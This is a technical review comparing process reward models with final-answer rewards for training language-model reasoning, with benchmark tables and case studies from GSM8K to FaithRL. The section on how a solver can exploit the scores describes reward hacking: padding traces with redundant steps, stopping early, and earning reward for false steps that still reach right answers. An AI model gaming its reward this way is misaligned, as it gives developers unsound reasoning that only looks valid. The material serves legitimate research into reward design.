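Some methods score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, rather than by the chance itself. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step by comparing its success rate with that of the previous step. This avoids penalizing a correct step just because the problem is hard. People reviewed 450 of the labels and changed 46, or about 10%. But this method would still accept the statement about Anna, which raised the success rate from 6 in 8 to 7 in 8.

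### Model judges and consensus filtering

A language model can also label the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared this with the other two sources of labels. They trained PRMs with 7 billion parameters on the different labels, then tested how well each PRM found the first error in ProcessBench solutions and chose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven test sets.

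| Source of labels | Training examples | First-error score (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote, without a PRM | n/a | n/a | 66.2% |

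Human labels were best for finding errors, even though their dataset was the smallest. The labels may not fully explain this result, because that dataset also contained different solutions, which OpenAI had selected to be instructive. The Qwen team's data allows a more direct comparison between continuations and the judge because both labeled the same solutions.

The continuation-trained PRM did better than the judge-trained one on grade-school problems, scoring 74.0 against 60.9, but much worse on olympiad-level ones. On OlympiadBench, it reported an error in 59% of error-free solutions, compared with 3% for the judge-trained PRM. This is what one would expect if correct steps in hard problems are often labeled incorrect.

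When choosing the best of eight solutions, the Qwen team's PRM trained on continuation labels did slightly better than those trained on judge or human labels, but none of them beat a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test only checks final answers, so a PRM can lose points for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad derivation. Several published PRMs had come to behave more like outcome reward models. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave the lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer.

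The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering would remove attempt B, because the judge would flag the statement about Anna but the continuations would indicate no error.

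For PRMs trained on continuations, Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking solutions by the last step's score rather than by the product or minimum of all the step scores. Each score estimates the final result from everything written so far, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The soft labels for attempt B multiply to only 0.41, even though the final step's label is 8 out of 8 and the trace ends in the right answer.

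*ScalePRM* (2025) has a model judge check each step several times independently and combines the verdicts, so it needs neither human labels nor known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without labels and reports that it beats a model judge by 8 to 14 points on parts of ProcessBench.

Judges are less reliable where the standard is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for models that search for documents, found that people agreed with its judge on 84% of step labels. A separate audit with a stronger model measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the text added useful information.

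Problems with exact rules avoid this difficulty. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates symbolic chains of reasoning, labels each step by whether it applies a rule validly, and trains a PRM on the labeled steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) builds step labels from planning problems.

### Step scores from final answers alone

A model can also learn to score steps without any step labels. PRIME, short for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, is the best-known method of this kind. It compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. One is a fixed reference model, and the other learns from right and wrong final answers. The reward for step t is

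rₜ = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

where β is a scaling constant. With β = 1, a step that the trained model considers three times as likely as the reference model does earns +1.10, and one that it considers half as likely earns −0.69.

The step rewards add up to the same quantity for the whole trace, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Training raises this total for traces with right answers and lowers it for traces with wrong ones, and this also produces the step scores. *AgentRM* (2025) explains that each step's reward is then the change in the expected final result from one step to the next.

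*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how PRIME uses these scores. The solver writes several attempts at each question, and a program checks their answers. PRIME updates the scoring model on those same attempts, so the scoring model keeps learning from the solver's latest behavior. PRIME then rewards the solver with a combination of step scores and the final-answer reward, comparing each attempt with the average of the others.

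This method needs no step labels, but it doesn't solve the problem of false steps that lead to right answers. If traces that wrongly call Anna the sibling usually end in the right answer, "Leo", the scoring model learns to favor them. Two published PRMs of this type, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit scores can also generalize worse than those of explicit reward models, possibly because they rely on superficial features of the wording. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which set out the theory, found no improvement from adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data. This may be because those labels also come from final answers and so add little new information.

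### How well do PRMs find the first error?

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A PRM must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. In one example, the task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then makes its first error by equating the cosine of an angle with the cosine of 180° minus that angle, although the two have opposite signs.

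Zheng and colleagues required at least three experts to agree on the location of each error. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three out of five experts agreed, so the test leaves out the most debatable cases. PRMs may therefore do worse on the traces they score during training.

The score for each set of problems is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A PRM that never reports an error scores 0. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels came close to this on Omni-MATH, where it accepted 95% of sound solutions but found only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

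These are the average scores of some well-known models:

| Model | How it learned to judge steps | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers only | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and judge | 73.5 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | Written analysis before each verdict | 75.8 |
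| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and judge | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model with a prompt | 87.9 |

Many recent PRMs write out an analysis before they give a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced one that also reads the rest of the trace and its own verdicts on earlier steps. It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make sensible use of it, whether it is correct on its own, and whether it helps answer the original question. The 14-billion-parameter version nearly matches Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. It scores lower mainly on grade-school problems (74.7 against 87.3) and higher on Omni-MATH (75.3 against 71.1).

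Reading ahead helps when the solver tries an idea and then drops it. In GPRM's own analysis, reading ahead cut the share of cases where the PRM misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. However, it could also make a PRM more likely to accept a false step that later reasoning uses smoothly, such as the one about Anna. It also takes more computation during a step-by-step search, because the solver has to finish the trace before the PRM can judge a step.

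The highest score in the table, 87.9, belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a PRM. GPRM's comparison includes no frontier model from 2026. Liu and colleagues report that models that reason better also tend to judge reasoning better, so a current frontier model would probably score higher. Using one to score every step of a long training run would be expensive, which is a reason to keep building smaller PRMs.

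An average can also hide how well a PRM handles the cases that matter most here, where a wrong step leads to a right answer. ProcessBench has 521 of these. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM correctly located the error in 58% on average across the four sets, its 7-billion-parameter version in 54%, the one trained on PRM800K in 38%, and Math-Shepherd's PRM in 14%. Even an imperfect PRM can therefore catch some errors that an outcome reward can't, though it would still miss many of them.

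Newer tests go beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the first-error task to logic and science. On Agent Error Bench, where the task is to find the first mistake in an AI agent's actions, GPRM-14B found the right step 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1.

### How a solver can exploit the scores

A PRM that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor training reward, because the solver adapts to it. The simplest way to exploit the reward is to add unnecessary steps. Under the sum rule, attempt A scores 3.70 and attempt B scores 2.85. If the solver adds a sentence to attempt B repeating that David's friend is Maria, and the PRM gives that sentence 0.99, B's total rises to 3.84, so the flawed attempt now scores higher than the sound one. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* has a similar weakness, because it adds up the scores of all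 later steps for each token.

Both the product and the minimum reward stopping early. A trace that names David and then ends scores 0.95 under either rule, while the whole of attempt A scores 0.73 under the product and 0.90 under the minimum. The solver could also write everything as one long step, so that the PRM gives one score instead of four. These effects are minor when choosing among complete solutions. Lightman and colleagues note only that the product slightly favors shorter solutions.

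Lightman and colleagues saw something like padding while collecting labels. In an early phase, people judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. It often got stuck in a long series of neutral steps, which were reasonable but barely made progress. No one was training the solver to do this, but it shows that a trace can pass a step-by-step check without making progress. Counting neutral steps as good did no harm when the PRM only chose among finished solutions, but it would reward padding if the PRM's scores were used as the training reward.

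PRMs are also worse at detecting redundancy than errors. On PRMBench, which gives separate scores for different kinds of fault, GPRM-14B scored 67.2 on redundant and circular steps, compared with 77.6 on the soundness of steps.

A solver can also find false steps that the PRM scores highly, and adding up scores magnifies these scoring errors. PURE, another training method that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes, addresses this by valuing a step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum, so one overrated step can't make up for a bad one. Padding doesn't help attempt B under this rule, because its lowest score is still 0.20. PURE also adds a reward for the final answer, which discourages stopping early. With an extra point for a right answer, a complete attempt A would earn 1.90 under the minimum rule, compared with 0.95 for the trace that stops at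 David.

Other fixes change the PRM or its labels. CoLD, from Liu and colleagues, trains the PRM to give scores that don't depend on length. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels correct but redundant steps "OK" instead of "good", which would let developers reward them less. Developers could also reward the change in score, since a sentence that adds nothing leaves the score unchanged. PRIME continually updates its scoring model, which soon learns to give lower scores to overrated steps that lead to wrong answers.

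Learned scorers are still not fully reliable. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs can suffer from severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, perhaps because there are too few good step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM brings back the weakness that developers removed by having a program check the answer, and proposes using programs to check the steps as well. Exact checks would stop a solver from earning reward for false steps, but not for padding. A program that rewards every true statement would reward "The friend of David is Maria" each time the solver wrote it.

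## Which reward gives better steps when both are tried on mathematics, graphs and logic?

Neither reward did better in every direct comparison. In competition mathematics, rewarding sound reasoning more than doubled the share of problems that a small model could solve with a valid derivation. On grade-school mathematics, the two rewards did equally well in one study and gave mixed results in another. A rule for rewarding steps raised accuracy on graph problems, but its designers didn't report whether the reasoning traces improved. On two harder deduction tasks, step rewards taught the models nothing useful.

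### Grade-school mathematics in 2022

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first broad comparison of the two rewards in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems and measured two kinds of error. Answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Step error is the share of right answers whose trace contains at least one wrong step. To measure step error, people checked 200 right answers from each version of the model. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly finds that he uses 12 masks in two days, but it writes in one step that "there are 2 days in a day".

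The reinforcement learning in this study was simpler than GRPO. The model wrote solutions, a selection rule kept some of them, and the model then learned to imitate those. The outcome version sampled 96 solutions to each problem and kept the ones with the right answer. The process version built a solution one step at a time, with a PRM picking the best of 96 candidates for each step. A third version also sampled 96 full solutions, but kept the one that an outcome reward model scored highest. This reward model learned only from final answers, but it estimated after every step whether the solution would end correctly.

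At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Some versions started from SFT on human-written solutions, and others from five worked examples in the prompt. In the last column, the lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the upper end counts errors that either marked.

| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Final choice by | Answer error | Step error (range) |
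|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in prompt | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT | Right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Examples in prompt | Right answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Examples in prompt | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT | None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
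| SFT | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT | Right answers | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| SFT | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The first two rows have similar answer errors but very different step errors, which supports Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb that low step error needs process feedback or something that imitates it. However, the rows don't compare two rewards, because one model was trained by reinforcement learning on answers and the other by imitating human solutions, which the study counts as process feedback.

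The last three rows come closer to doing so, with step errors of 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%. With 200 solutions per version, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the differences are too small to separate the versions. The PRM also had little chance to differ from the outcome model, because it began as a copy of that model and then learned from human labels on only 1,560 solutions.

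For models that started from examples in the prompt, the choice of reward seemed to matter more. Step error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome model's scores replaced the plain check of the answer, even though the outcome model was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer in order to check it. But when only errors marked by both raters are counted, the plain answer check did slightly better, with 2.1% step error against 2.6%.

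### The same problems with GRPO

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K using GRPO with five rewards. They computed the process reward with a program instead of a PRM. The program compares each calculation in the trace with those in the dataset's solution. The reward is the share of steps that match, with a deduction if the trace has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution. Three of the runs mixed this reward with the outcome reward.

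| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid traces (45 problems) | Steps that match the solution (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |

The step reward produced the most right answers but the fewest valid traces. The steps-only model's traces differed in length from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the answer-only model. They often repeated steps or left a line of reasoning and later returned to it, and GPT-4o, which labeled the errors, frequently found contradictions in them. The paper's table contradicts its abstract, which states that the step reward led to more valid steps and to lengths closer to the reference solutions.

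These trace results come from 45 problems, so the gap between 22% and 40% is ten valid traces against eighteen, which could be due to chance. The gap between the steps-only model and the 90% mixture, ten against 27, is less likely to be. The paper also lists a measure called CoT-Pass@1, which is only the share of right answers. Wen and colleagues introduced a different measure under almost the same name, which also requires the reasoning to be sound.

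The way GRPO works plausibly explains the gain in accuracy. Each question had only five attempts. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all five attempts fail in 59% of groups, and the model then learns nothing from an answer-only reward. A step reward still distinguishes a trace with three matching calculations from a trace with none. It also mostly includes the outcome reward, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer. One problem asks how much crepe paper is needed to go around a rectangle of 20 by 15 feet. The answer-only model multiplied the sides and got 300 square feet, while the steps-only model correctly added all four sides and got 70 feet.

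Each reward had only one training run, though. A reward that gave steps 10% of the weight did worse than one that gave them none, and one that gave them 50% did better. The researchers suggest that the step and final-answer signals conflict when steps have a low weight, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

### A rule against invented edges

Graph problems allow a more exact check. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two synthetic tasks. Each prompt describes a network's nodes and edges, and the model has to decide whether two nodes are connected or find the shortest path from one to the other.

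Here too, the process reward is a rule rather than a learned PRM. A program rebuilds the graph from the prompt and checks the edges and distances that the model mentions. A right answer adds 1 point and each correct step adds 0.05, while inventing an edge or a distance subtracts 2. Leaving aside small rewards for format, a right answer with six correct steps scores 1.3. If one of those six steps uses an invented edge, the total drops to −0.75. A wrong answer with six correct steps scores 0.3, which is higher than the right answer with the invented edge. Since the rule still rewards the answer, the experiment compares an outcome reward alone with an outcome reward plus a check of the steps.

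With GRPO, the step rule gave higher accuracy in every setting:

| Model and starting point | Answer only, both tasks | With step rule, both tasks | Answer only, shortest path | With step rule, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.0% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen after SFT | 80.5% | 96.7% | 64.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama | 81.7% | 93.2% | 72.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama after SFT | 59.2% | 93.5% | 24.2% | 93.2% |

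All the large differences are on shortest path, the harder task. On connectivity, final scores were between 91% and 97% with both rewards. Part of the advantage may come from more stable training. Some of the Llama runs collapsed, and for three settings the researchers used a checkpoint from about 3 passes through the data instead of the planned 8. The rule made almost no difference with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of the model's earlier attempts instead of new ones.

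All of these figures measure final answers. The researchers don't report how many traces contained an invented edge under each reward, which would show whether the steps improved.

The advantage mostly disappeared on real tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the GRPO models on eight such tasks, including multi-hop questions, common-sense reasoning and planning with toy blocks. With two models and two starting points for each, the eight tasks gave 32 comparisons between the rewards. The step rule did better in 17 and the answer-only reward in 15.

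The paper's average gains are hard to use, partly because its text and table disagree. For models without SFT, the text reports average gains of 13% with the step rule and 8% without it, but the figures in the table average to about 8% and 2.5%. For models with SFT, the text reports 19% and 24%, while the table's figures average to about 19% and 21%. These are also averages of relative gains, which a low starting score can distort. Llama's average gain with SFT and the step rule is listed as 36.5%, mostly because its score on one planning task rose from 7% to 37%, but its mean score over the eight tasks fell from 45% to 41%.

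### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

The researchers also broke some of the real questions into single-step questions and put these to Qwen separately. The results include StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts:

| StrategyQA | Before training | After the best reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all sub-answers right | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| Right answer, at least one sub-answer wrong | 37.7% | 38.9% |
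| Wrong answer, all sub-answers right | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Wrong answer, at least one sub-answer wrong | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Both before and after training, 54% of the model's right answers came with a wrong sub-answer. The share of questions it got wrong despite knowing every sub-answer fell slightly, so training may have helped it combine facts it knew. On Knowledge Crosswords, a set of multiple-choice questions about linked facts, nearly all the right answers came with a wrong sub-answer.

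Zhang and colleagues think this shows that the model makes up its way to the answer or takes a different route from the one people would take. Guessing explains some of this, since a coin toss gets half of all yes/no questions right, and Qwen got 66% right when it had missed a sub-answer. Like the sub-questions in CofCA, the method tests what the model knows and doesn't check the trace it wrote. It also doesn't compare the two rewards. The totals for the "best" trained model match those of the answer-only GRPO model, and the paper gives no such figures for the model trained with the step rule.

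### Step rewards that taught nothing

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had less success with process rewards. They built two synthetic tasks in which about half of the questions can't be answered. In one, the model gets statements such as "a crab cake at Harvest Table costs 17 dollars", along with price differences between dishes, and must work out the price of another dish. If the chain of equations has a gap, the right answer is "Unknown". In the other, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules.

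Answer-only GRPO failed completely on the price task. All three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, learned to answer "Unknown" to every question, so they scored 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the others. The untrained models had solved fewer than 1% of the answerable questions, so "Unknown" was by far the easiest way to earn a reward. Once every attempt in a group is "Unknown", all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to correct the behavior.

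One might expect a step reward to help, because a model that works out the first three prices correctly could earn something for them. The researchers tried many versions:

- They split traces into steps at sentences, at line breaks and at explicit step markers.
- They rewarded the answer and the reasoning separately, and also combined the two with different weights.
- They scored steps with a language model as the judge, with a rule that matched intermediate values, and with a heuristic based on the model's uncertainty.

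None of these gave a useful training signal for any model on either task. This is discouraging for process rewards, especially because rule-based matching should be exact on the price task. However, the result comes from a short appendix without figures, so we can't tell whether the models wrote too few correct steps to learn from or the scores rewarded the wrong things. The researchers add that even the plausible reward designs were highly specific to one task, while they wanted a general method.

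Two other methods did work. The first was to start with easier problems. This took the 3-billion-parameter model to 94% on the price task, but the smallest model still learned nothing. The second, called ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group of five attempts. If all five attempts fail, the added solution gets an advantage of about +2.2 and each failure about −0.4, so the model can still learn from the group. With ANCHOR, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99%. Liu and colleagues measured only answers, so we learn little about the steps from either method.

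### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case of developers rejecting process rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, with one rule that checks the answer and another that checks the format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, for outcomes or steps, because it had observed that models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

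DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, lists two further reasons the company gave for abandoning them: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Models also exploited PRMs in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), where those trained with PRM scores produced nonsense or unnecessary steps until the researchers limited the rewards.

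These are good reasons to be wary of learned scorers, but they apply less to an exact rule like the one for graphs, which needs no retraining and is hard to fool about whether an edge exists. DeepSeek also used a reward that depended on the trace itself. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, so for R1 the company rewarded the share of words in the right language, and accepted slightly worse performance in return for readable text.

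### Rewarding a sound proof

Ten months later, DeepSeek trained a model with a learned judge of reasoning after all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. Models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then rated them as correct.

Their judge, called a verifier, reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained it on proofs that mathematicians had scored, rewarding it for matching their scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults, much as a solver can reach the right answer through false steps. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether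 the faults were real and justified the score. When they used its feedback to train the verifier, the second judge's average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

The researchers then used the verifier to train the prover. The prover had to write a proof and grade it, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails receives a reward of 0.24, but it receives nothing if it calls the proof perfect. As the prover improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on its new proofs, extra work that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced the human labels.

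The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. It used a lot of computation at test time, writing and revising many proofs per problem, and mathematicians assessed the final proofs. A learned judge can evidently support large-scale training if its developers keep improving it. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching model by rewarding only final answers, so their result doesn't measure how much the change of reward contributed.

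### Competition problems with and without a rubric

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding the whole solution. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 9,000 problems with the same settings. One copy received 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The other received a score from a rubric reward model, which grades the whole solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem.

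The criteria target faults that people had found in the answer-only model's solutions, even when the final answer was right. The most striking is what the researchers call a Miracle Step, where the correct result appears without a derivation. One example asks for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, the model states the right pair without deriving it, checks it for n = 1 and claims it is the only one.

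Memory probably plays a part in Miracle Steps. The researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and checked whether its 64 most likely answers included the correct one. They did for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other faults.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the solutions of both models. The main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems that a model solves with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. These are the results for AIME 2024, along with the number of right answers that had each kind of fault:

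| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap between standard and verified score | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations without checking that they are allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rubric model gave better answers and better reasoning on all four test sets and at every number of attempts. Harmless errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for mistakes. A strict program like those used for mazes would reject solutions with such errors, so it might show a smaller gain in fully valid traces.

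The evaluation may be circular because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged the final results. If Gemini misses some kind of error, the rubric model could learn to make that error without penalty. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias toward the rubric model. Gemini's judging is therefore unlikely to have distorted the results much, but the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the rubrics themselves or from Gemini's skill as a teacher.

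The study also shows why an ordinary PRM might have failed here. The researchers tested how well three scorers could detect unsound reasoning behind right answers. The rubric model had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model given a list of common faults and 0.38 for an existing PRM with 7 billion parameters. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were unsound.

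### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Task | Source of the step reward | Effect on answers | Effect on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | PRM trained on human labels | Slightly better than answer-only | No difference after SFT |
| Palandye and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Rule that matches calculations | 64% right, against 54% | Fewer valid traces with steps alone, more with a 90% mixture (45 problems) |
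| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic graphs | Rule against invented edges | Better on synthetic tasks, no clear winner on real ones | Not compared |
| Liu and colleagues | Price equations and logic | Rules, a model judge and a heuristic | No useful effect | Not reported |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics, code and logic | Learned PRM, dropped early | No comparison | No comparison |
| Shao and colleagues | Proofs | Verifier for whole proofs, with a second judge | No answer-only version | No answer-only version |
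| Mang and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Rubric model for whole solutions | Better on four test sets | Far more problems solved by sound reasoning |

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the step signal explains part of the pattern. Suppose 100 attempts reach the right answer, 70 through sound reasoning and 30 through flawed reasoning. An outcome reward reinforces all of them. A scorer that catches 60% of the flawed attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones leaves 63 sound and 12 flawed, so 84% of the reinforced attempts are sound. If the scorer instead wrongly rejects 60% of the sound attempts, it leaves 28 sound and 12 flawed. The sound share is then 70%, the same as with the outcome reward, and training has lost most of its good examples. The weak PRM in Mang and colleagues' test may be closer to the second case, and the solver can also learn to exploit its mistakes.

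The GSM8K rule correctly identifies calculations that match the reference solution, but it doesn't check whether the trace makes sense as a whole. A model can satisfy it with repetitive and contradictory text as long as the right numbers appear. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have prevented this, although 45 problems are too few to be sure. The rubric model and DeepSeek's verifier both score the whole argument, which may be why training with them produced sounder reasoning.

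The comparison also depends on how often a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong. This is truer of easy problems than of hard ones. In ProcessBench, solutions with correct answers rarely contained wrong steps on grade-school problems, but about half did on the hardest olympiad-level problems. A process reward therefore has much more to add on competition problems, where models can remember answers or assume what they should prove, than on grade-school problems, where an outcome reward already penalizes most wrong steps.

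The same reasoning applies to the other tasks. An invented edge will often ruin a shortest path, so the outcome reward and the step rule mostly favor the same behavior. The rule's main benefit there is probably faster and steadier learning, which would explain why it raised accuracy most where answer-only training did badly. In the price task, a model can answer every unanswerable question correctly without a single correct step. Outcome rewards are weakest there and a good step reward ought to help most, but nobody has yet found one that works.

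The successful step rewards used with GRPO or its relatives (the graph rule, the GSM8K rule, the rubric and the proof verifier) each give one score for the whole trace rather than separate credit for each step. A correct step can therefore lose reward because of other steps in a bad trace, as in attempt C at the birdwatching question. These experiments support checking the reasoning as well as the answer, but they provide little evidence about whether scoring each step separately would work better than grading the whole trace.

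## In questions answered from documents, does rewarding the steps help?

In the most direct comparison, rewarding the steps made far more of them rely on the supplied evidence. Overall accuracy rose for one of the two models and stayed level for the other. The comparison uses multi-hop questions with the documents in the prompt, as did Kabra and colleagues, who found that an answer-only reward raised containment. Its step reward credits each step separately, unlike the step rewards that succeeded on graphs and in mathematics.

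### How FaithRL checks a step

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a version of MuSiQue that includes questions that can't be answered from the supplied paragraphs. The right response to those questions is "I don't know".

Checking the steps requires knowing which facts a question depends on. MuSiQue supplies these as sub-questions with answers, which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites as statements. If a question asks what year the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the evidence set might state that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. The same Llama model then judges whether each sentence in the trace relies only on facts in that set.

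Gui and colleagues call a step that passes the check "faithful", by which they mean that the required evidence supports it. This report calls that groundedness. They don't mean that the step reflects the model's internal computation. The check doesn't test whether one step follows from another, but it does reject true statements that the question doesn't need.

### How it changes the credit

FaithRL starts with GRPO's advantage for the whole trace and then adjusts it for each step. In the version that worked best, evidence-backed steps in a trace with a positive advantage keep the full advantage, and other steps get nothing. In a trace with a negative advantage, unbacked steps take the full penalty and backed steps take none. Applied to the four attempts at the birdwatching question, the rule gives:

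| Attempt | Advantage under GRPO | Birdwatcher | Friend | Friend's sibling | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | David: +1 | Maria: +1 | Tom: +1 | Leo: +1 |
| B | +1 | David: +1 | Maria: +1 | Anna (wrong): 0 | Leo, as Anna's son: 0 |
| C | −1 | David: 0 | Maria: 0 | Tom: 0 | Omar (wrong): −1 |
| D | −1 | Paul (wrong): −1 | Ruth (wrong): −1 | Jack (wrong): −1 | Ben (wrong): −1 |

The false statement about Anna is no longer rewarded, and the three correct steps in attempt C are no longer penalized for the mistake at the end. But the rule only scales an existing advantage, so if every attempt in a group gives a wrong answer, the model still learns nothing, however good some of the steps were.

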